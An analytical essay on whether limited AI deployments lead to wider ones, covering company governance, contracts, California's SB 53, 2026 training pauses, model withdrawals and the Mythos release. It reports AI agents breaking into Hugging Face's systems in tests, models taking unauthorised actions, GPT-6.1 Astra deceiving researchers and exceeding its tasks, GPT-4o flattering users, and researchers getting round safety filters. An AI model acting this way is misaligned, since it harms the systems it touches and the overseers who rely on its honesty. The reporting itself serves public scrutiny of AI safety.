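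Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard have the opposite worry. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they argue that both companies let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice for a mission. The only precedent they find is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and they say the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The best-known dispute began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. If a guardian blocks step B, the owners may similarly move B somewhere else.

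Companies can also remove limits built into their own structure. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits at up to 100 times the money they put in. When it restructured in October 2025, it replaced this arrangement with ordinary, uncapped shares.

That restructuring gave outsiders some unusual leverage. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed to know that those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, would not go to court to stop it. Both agreed not to object after OpenAI had made a series of undertakings:

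- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business.
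- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes in how it governs itself.

On paper, the committee can therefore block a release. An attorney general can also go to court over a breach, which no one can do over a broken safety framework alone. But an employee or customer can't bring that case and would have to persuade an attorney general to act. The attorneys general also had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI still wanted something from them.

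Like the old board, the committee needs the staff to accept its decisions. The two boards also began with the same members, except for the committee's chair. But a delayed launch would hurt employees much less than losing their chief executive and perhaps the value of their shares. The committee could probably halt one model without a staff revolt, so its narrower power may be more useful than the old board's power to dismiss Altman.

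### What a contract can rule out

A customer can bind a developer with a contract that the customer itself can enforce. For example, a hospital that buys an AI agent to propose payments could have the developer agree in writing that the agent will never pay anyone without an employee's approval. If the developer switches on automatic payments anyway, the hospital can sue. But the promise protects only that hospital, and only until the contract ends. By then, the developer may have stopped selling the supervised version.

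The two parties to a contract can also agree to drop a term that matters to other people. OpenAI used to promise that licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity, not investors. Its agreement with Microsoft therefore excluded AGI. In October 2025 the two companies extended Microsoft's rights to 2032 and included models built after OpenAI reaches AGI. The public was not a party to the contract and had no right to object.

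A supplier may still keep to a limit at its own expense, and giving up a large customer to do so is better evidence of commitment than any wording in a policy. Anthropic bars the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused and lost the contract.

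But a limit rules out only the step B that it describes. Journalists later asked Amodei about a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Iran, which reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei didn't know how the military had used the system, but said that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Krishan reports Nong's criticism that Anthropic defines its limits by types of use and not by results. Some people may have accepted Anthropic's military work because they assumed that the two limits ruled out much more than they did. Volokh similarly argues that how much a gun right reassures people depends on how broad it is.

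### Evaluators with a pass to the building

The embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September 2026 are to verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. This could fill a gap in earlier outside testing. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to say how its outside tests related to internal use, and some of those tests took place after many of its staff had started using the model.

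In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

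The tasks Amodei described don't include blocking a release, and under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to release a system. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard publication as only the first of three stages. The second is a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a system, and the third is a law that makes the arrangement last. They compare the outsider's power to that of a station in a rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

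How much evaluators reassure a worried employee depends on how the employee expects the company to reach step B. Six people with access to the building could deter managers from quietly ignoring their own rules, because the managers would have to expect a public report. But if the company openly rewrote the rules, as Anthropic did in February, the evaluators would have no breach to find and could only criticise the new rules, as anyone else could. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably also end the arrangement, although it would have to explain why.

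### When a published promise becomes a legal duty

California has given published frameworks some legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and protects employees who work on such risks if they report serious dangers.

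SB 53 works differently from a constitutional right because the company writes the rules itself, in a framework. The framework must cover certain topics, such as how the company defines its danger thresholds, but the state sets no maximum level of risk. The law stops the company from violating its current framework, but the company can replace it with a weaker one at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For the smallest company covered by the strictest rules, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

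An employee also needs to check which document contains the promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI keeps its governance framework separate from its older Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may not bind the company under the act, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply to it. Companies may also promise less if their promises are legally binding, because a firm that could be penalized for missing an ambitious goal has a reason to call it an aspiration. Anthropic's rewrite came almost eight weeks after the act took effect, but there is no direct evidence that this incentive influenced it, and Anthropic gave a different reason.

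Voluntary promises helped to produce SB 53. GovAI and Mowshowitz both describe company frameworks as a basis for it and for New York's similar RAISE Act. That may be the frameworks' most lasting effect, since Anthropic can rewrite its own policy in a board meeting but can't repeal a statute. But California's legislature could repeal SB 53 by an ordinary majority, and Congress could override it.

Governments can also block a release. Besides the June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models, the US government had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed what it could do. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the public got the model on 9 July. These interventions were more forceful than anything an evaluator or trustee has done, but they couldn't have reassured anyone beforehand, because employees and customers had no published standard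 for which models the government would hold back, or for how long.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a more predictable version. Amodei had supported SB 53 in 2025 because the dangers still seemed too unclear for stricter rules. By June 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory outside tests for the largest models and a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks, modelled on US aircraft regulation. Some people who want the government to stop a dangerous model will fear that the government would later use the same power against companies it dislikes. The proposal therefore limits the power to four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three) and calls for safeguards against political favouritism. This applies Volokh's argument to the regulator, since limiting B lets people who distrust the government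 support A. How much the limit reassures them will depend on whether they expect courts to enforce it.

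## Can a company stop or reverse a step more easily?

A company can stop even when no law or contract requires it to, and it can usually do so faster than a legislature. In Volokh's marijuana example, voters are left with a strict ban because repeal needs 55% of the vote and only half of them support repeal.

The street cameras are hard to remove for a different reason, which is that the city can't get back the money it paid for them. Before the purchase, 58% of voters would rather have no cameras than full surveillance, and that would be enough to have the cameras taken down later. But that 58% includes the 18% of voters who objected only to the price, and they have no reason to want the cameras removed once the city has paid. Only 40% then want them gone.

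A chief executive can halt a launch without the support of 55% of any group. That makes a slope shallower if the people in charge regret a step, but it doesn't help a safety lead whose colleagues are pleased with the step. The executive can also lift a halt as easily as impose it, whereas a legislature that has banned something needs another vote to allow it. And a team that would hesitate over a permanent change may approve one it can switch off the next day, even if it never does.

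### What the companies stopped in 2026

A company can stop training a model, stop using it internally or stop its release, and customers directly notice only the last. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several halts between August and November 2026, and news reports tended to call them all pauses.

| What stopped | Kind of halt | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Training | Two weeks | Resumed with more monitoring |
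| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Training | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Internal use and training | Varied | Could resume once it met the rules |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Release | Several weeks, according to OpenAI | Released on 3 September |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Training | Several weeks | Mostly resumed |
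| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic: first stage of its next model | Training | At least six weeks | Planned for January |

OpenAI halted some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

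On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios described this as a slower release in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), although the steps OpenAI had announced concerned testing and internal work. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of both the development and the release.

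None of these announcements names the person who gave the orders. Altman defended the orders publicly, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the first announcement and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time with its safeguards off, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the delay may explain little of the improvement.

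Anthropic at first argued, in a 186-page report on 14 August, that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had already paused some work after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* gives a narrower account, in which Anthropic paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. Most of the training had resumed by the time the public heard about the pause.

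Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. It is hard to tell how much of this disruption came from the company's response to the incidents, because the engineers began moving in April, before the company reported the incidents in July. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, so a manager couldn't call the engineers back early.

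### The model that never came out

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers and users intend.

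OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but in tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI stopped this planned step toward greater autonomy shortly before launch, when it had presumably paid for most of the development.

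OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra but not the series. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By OpenAI's figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out.

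Several researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, found it odd that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, wanted independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the fault. A successor could therefore pass those tests and still have the fault in untested situations.

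### Six weeks before the next model

Anthropic's November delay came at a much earlier stage. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. He said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

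Nolan described this as a pause in the model's release, but Anthropic had no finished model to hold back and kept selling its existing models. A later start will probably delay the launch, although the company could make up some of the time by shortening another stage.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, losing six weeks of work means losing about as much progress as losing three months would have in 2025.

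According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. This restricts a step toward greater AI autonomy that happens inside the company, where customers would never see it.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, whereas the earlier halts at both companies followed a breach or worrying test results. But he called a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Anthropic would have to reach that conclusion itself, so a worried employee has to trust its leaders' judgement.

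A temporary halt may not make step B, the one a safety lead fears, any less likely, because a release delayed from October to November still happens. But the delay could help if the company used it to reduce the harm B would do to outsiders.

Former insiders judged the August pauses in much the same way. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded a safety nonprofit, expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check alignment internally.

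### Did investors welcome the delay?

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of Amodei's announcement and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. One day's price is poor evidence that investors reward caution, but if they do, the next chief executive who considers a halt has less to fear from them.

30 November was only the stock's seventh day of trading, so nobody knew how much it normally moved in a day. On the previous trading day, before the company announced any delay, it gained 10.98%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). More than half of the rise on 30 November came after the market opened, when investors had already had a chance to read about the delay.

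Other news could have moved the price too. The Korean news article *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) suggests that safety measures had raised confidence in the company, but also that bargain-hunters were buying because the price had fallen below the original $83 the week before. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4% that day, and shares in Cloudflare, which sells internet security, rose 11.9% amid reports that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption.

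Even if the delay caused the whole rise, investors may have taken it as a sign that Anthropic was far enough ahead to delay safely. A company in third place couldn't expect the same response. To learn how investors treat caution, we would need to compare many delays at several listed companies and subtract the movement of the wider market. OpenAI's halts in August and September can't be part of that comparison because the public couldn't yet buy its shares.

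### Taking a model away from its users

In all of these cases, the company stopped something that customers didn't yet have. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face breach, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody outside the company had built anything on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, had also taken part in the breach. OpenAI argued that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

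On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed several older models from the menu, including GPT-4o. Some users had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its warm manner. They objected so strongly that Altman promised within about a day to restore it for paying subscribers. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

Some people had good reasons to want GPT-4o gone. Critics blamed its flattery of users for harm to vulnerable people, and several families sued. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though at ChatGPT's size that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI was able to retire the model, but six months later than planned, after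 most users had moved on.

An earlier reversal was much easier. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users even more, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Hardly anyone had come to rely on the new version, and users got back the one they knew.

The earlier figures for the AI agent show why timing matters. After the pilot, a general release costs another 30 and brings in another 40, so the company should cancel it if it expects more than 10 in damage to itself. Once it has spent the 30, it should withdraw the product only if it expects more than 40 in damage. If withdrawing also meant paying 25 to customers who had dropped another supplier, that threshold would rise to 65. A company that expects 30 in damage should therefore cancel the release if it hasn't yet launched, but keep the product on the market if it has. This is true even if its managers are not prone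 to escalation of commitment.

Companies sometimes withdraw a popular feature for good. Facebook used to recognise faces in photographs and suggest whom to tag. By November 2021, more than a third of its daily users, over 600 million people, had switched face recognition on. That month, the company announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people.

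Judging by the number of users, Facebook's face recognition should have been far harder to remove than GPT-4o. But users lost only a small convenience, because they could still tag their friends by hand. Facebook also had strong reasons to stop, having agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over face data in Illinois. What users would lose seems to matter more than how many there are. A company may find it harder to withdraw an AI agent from a hospital that has reorganised its payments around it than to withdraw a chatbot from millions of people who occasionally use it to write a birthday message.

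Deleting the face data also made it more expensive for Facebook to reverse its decision, which is the opposite of a cost-lowering slope. But the company kept the underlying software, which was still available for other purposes after the tagging feature had gone. In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts.

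### Weights that nobody can call back

Some access steps can't be reversed. While a model's weights stay on the developer's computers, customers have to send their requests there, and the developer can refuse to answer. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and deleting the original file doesn't delete those copies.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't switch the model off, watch for misuse or make anyone install a safer version. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but someone planning a crime will ignore it. Users with modest resources can also retrain many such models to answer requests that the original refused.

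When Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's planned open-weight model in July 2025, he gave as a reason that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). He set no new date, but OpenAI published two open-weight models less than four weeks later, on 5 August. The company could have extended the delay with another short message, but it could not have recovered the weights after publishing them.

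Even a limited release of weights can become a general one. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers only. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta's requests to take down copies didn't stop them from spreading. People who had supported access for researchers but opposed access for everyone got the outcome they opposed, without Meta making a second decision.

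Theft would have the same effect, even if the developer never meant to publish the model. Amodei said one of the main reasons for Anthropic's delay was to better protect the next model's weights. That work is worth doing before training begins, because there are no weights to steal yet.

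## How can a slope be told from a trend?

The LLaMA leak is unusually easy to explain. Nobody outside Meta could have posted the weights if Meta hadn't sent them to researchers, so the limited release made the leak possible. More often, we know only that a company let a few people use a model and later let everyone use it. The wider release might have happened even without the limited one.

Volokh closes his article with a similar puzzle. In 1993 the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines, and its vice-chairwoman said there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The action on cigarette machines may have led to the ban, but Princeton might have banned smoking anyway, as California had already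 done in most restaurants in 1995 and in bars in 1998.

Volokh connects slopes with path dependence, the idea that an early choice can set the course for later ones. A may have been decisive in making B law, but people looking back easily assume that powerful social forces made B inevitable. They can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit A with a law that would have passed anyway. Volokh had meant to illustrate his article with real slopes, but he found it very hard to tell whether A had caused B, so he used hypothetical examples.

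He writes that his analysis "cries out for empirical research". He suggests statistical models, detailed histories of subjects such as income tax and police surveillance, and studies of cases where a slippery slope seemed likely but did not occur. He expects different mechanisms to need different kinds of study.

### Other reasons why B might follow A

Rising capability can lead to both steps. A company with a strong model has more reason to try it on a few customers first, and also more to gain from selling it to everyone. These invented figures for 32 companies show how misleading that can be:

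| | Took A | Of these, later took B | Skipped A | Of these, later took B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models | 12 | 9 (75%) | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Weak models | 4 | 1 (25%) | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| All companies | 16 | 10 (63%) | 16 | 6 (38%) |

Among companies with equally good models, A makes no difference to the chance of B, even though the chance in the bottom row is 63% with A and 38% without it. There are far fewer than 32 real companies at the frontier of AI, so nobody can sort them by model quality in this way with much confidence.

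A company may also have planned both steps from the start, which can be a rational way to launch a product. There can still be a slope in that case. If the company would have abandoned B without the data from A, then A made B more likely, and blocking A would also have blocked B. If the company would have gone ahead with B anyway, then A came first but did not make B more likely.

Finally, we tend to remember the sequences that continued. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave a small group of partners access, and a year later it still hadn't released the model generally. Hardly anyone mentions Voice Engine in arguments about slippery slopes. If 20 companies run restricted pilots and five of them later open up, narrow access led to wide access a quarter of the time, but someone who collects only those five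 will conclude that it always does.

### Four tests

No single test separates a slope from all of these explanations, but four together can narrow them down:

| Test | Result that suggests a slope | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What did companies that skipped A do? | Few of them took B | Public release dates, and enough similar companies |
| Did B come sooner than capability and rivals' progress predict? | Yes | Public test results, or better, the company's own forecasts |
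| Do documents show A's effects entering the decision on B? | Yes | Minutes and release-review records |
| Did B stop when the proposed mechanism disappeared? | Yes | An event that removed the mechanism and little else |

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. The company feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published only a version about a twelfth the size. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

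In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its much larger GPT-3 to approved developers through an online interface. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021 and opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but other companies reached wide access without doing so. AI21 Labs opened an interface to its Jurassic-1 models in August 2021 with no waiting list, three months before OpenAI dropped its own. Google published all of T5, a text model about seven times the size of GPT-2, in October 2019, then kept its chatbot LaMDA from most of the public for years. So a company could offer wide access without taking a cautious first step, and releasing one model openly didn't always lead it to do the same with the next. AI21's decision may not have been independent of OpenAI's, however. AI21 skipped the cautious first step itself, but it had watched OpenAI build a business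 on GPT-3 and may have been responding to the step OpenAI took.

Others could already build a model like GPT-2 by the time OpenAI released it in full. In August 2019 two young researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The timing of ChatGPT's release is harder to explain by what companies could build. OpenAI had been selling similar models, trained to follow instructions, since January 2022, and Anthropic had finished a first version of Claude that summer but held it back. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out because they feared a competitor would launch a chatbot first. If so, fear of competitors determined the date more than OpenAI's earlier releases did.

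OpenAI's own documents provide the best evidence of a slope. When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI said that lessons from deploying GPT-3 and Codex, its programming model, had informed the safety measures. By the company's account, then, experience from earlier releases made the next one easier, as in a cost-lowering slope.

OpenAI also cited GPT-2 when it explained the GPT-3 interface, but as a warning. It said a company can restrict who uses an interface and for what, but misuse of a model is hard to prevent once the model is published. It added that it needed revenue for research and that few others could afford to run such a large model.

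Something close to the fourth test occurred in spring 2021, when OpenAI discovered that some players of AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. If OpenAI had been widening access because nothing bad had happened, this discovery should have stopped or at least slowed the expansion. Instead, the game's maker added filters, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list about seven months later. So a clean record probably wasn't why OpenAI widened access. It may have done so because its safeguards had improved, which was the reason it gave.

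The interface therefore probably did help to bring about ChatGPT, while the staging of GPT-2 probably contributed very little.

People who wanted OpenAI to publish its models could see a slope in the other direction. They might have accepted a nine-month delay for GPT-2, only to find that OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. But there is good evidence that OpenAI planned to become less open. Its charter of April 2018 said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In January 2016 one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, had emailed Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. OpenAI published that email in 2024, after Musk sued it, so someone explaining the GPT-3 decision in 2020 would have had the charter but not the email.

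### Mythos, from February to June

Anthropic moved much faster with Mythos. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version went into internal use on 24 February, after Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. Anthropic had never taken this precaution before.

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

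Whether this could be a slope depends partly on what we count as B. When a user asks Fable 5 for help with hacking, or with most topics in biology and chemistry, a separate system is supposed to catch the request and pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Someone who supported Glasswing might have feared that everyone would eventually get Mythos's hacking skills. That hasn't happened, unless users can get around the filters, but the public did get the rest of the model in June.

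#### Was it the plan all along?

In April, Anthropic said that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that its eventual goal was for its users to deploy models of that class safely and at scale. It said in the same announcement that it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. When it launched its second new Opus model of the spring, Anthropic expected to bring Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) dates this to 28 May.

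The company had therefore stated its aim of a wide release on the day it announced the narrow one, so the idea can't have come from Glasswing. Glasswing could still have affected the date, because "eventual" might have meant 2027. The system card notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required it to restrict the model. No published rule specified when the restriction should end.

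#### Were the safeguards ready?

Anthropic said it was waiting because it lacked strong enough safeguards, and there is evidence that it worked hard on them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number working on the problem. An outside contest lasting more than 1,000 hours produced no general way to bypass the filters, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short first test.

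The public statements are hard to reconcile, however. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later, it called its safeguards robust enough for general release. Yet Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions thousands of hours of testing in the weeks before the launch, so some version of the safeguards must have existed by 2 June.

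Anthropic may have meant that the safeguards weren't finished. But outsiders can't tell whether the last week brought a decisive test result or a decision to accept the safeguards as they were. The extra staffing also suggests that Anthropic already wanted to release the model and built the safeguards to make that possible, which fits a plan better than a lucky breakthrough.

#### Had rivals caught up?

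Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. By the first test, this counts against a slope, because a rival had released a seemingly equal model within weeks of Glasswing.

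But the models weren't equal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of tests and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. Some earlier comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The estimate for Mythos is rough, with a likely range of three to 13 months.

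What Anthropic believed at the time matters more for explaining the June release than who was actually ahead. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, so it evidently didn't think most of them had caught up, though it may have felt some urgency. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting flaws.

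A trend in hacking ability is a poor guide to when Anthropic should have released Fable 5, which blocks requests for hacking. If we take Epoch AI's estimate literally, a model on that trend would have matched Mythos Preview in about November, five months after Fable 5 came out. By that measure the June release looks early, as we would expect if Glasswing had sped it up.

The trend also keeps changing. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded even the faster trend. A fourfold increase takes 16 months at the slower rate and a little over nine at the faster one, so a model released with that increase after 12 months would be ahead of the November trend but behind the February one.

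Rising capability probably contributed to both of Anthropic's steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. The same improvements therefore gave Anthropic reason both to restrict Mythos and to sell it. Cost may also have mattered, since Anthropic charged less than half as much for Fable 5 as for Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was presumably cheaper to run.

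#### What the June order can tell us

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both new models because of a US government export order. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

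The release stopped when the government lost confidence in the safeguards and resumed once they were stronger. This resembles the fourth test, but it was the government that made the release depend on the safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw didn't justify a recall. The episode is therefore better evidence of what officials would accept than of why Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Better filters may not have been the only reason officials relented. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

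Cancelling Glasswing in May and changing nothing else would have been a cleaner test of a slope. Anthropic would probably still have released Fable 5, because it had announced that goal and was testing the filters separately. Glasswing may have made the release somewhat safer, since its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But Anthropic said that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so many of them had probably not been fixed. Planned staging and new safeguards therefore explain the June release better than either a slope from Glasswing or rivals catching up.

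### What companies keep to themselves

That conclusion rests largely on what Anthropic chose to publish. A company has good reason to describe a release as planned and safe, and very little reason to report that its staff felt unable to stop. So its public statements will tend to point to planned staging and better safeguards, whatever happened inside the company.

An internal forecast from March, before Anthropic had announced any partners, could settle much of the question. If Anthropic already expected to release a Mythos-class model in June, Glasswing made little difference to the date. If it expected to wait until 2027 and changed its mind after hearing from the partners, a slope becomes much more likely. Release-review records could then show whether anyone cited the partners' experience as a reason to release the model.

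Internal documents occasionally become public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post, which described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. The post is useful evidence of what the company thought of Mythos before Glasswing, but it was drafted for the public and wouldn't necessarily show what executives were saying to each other about a wider release.

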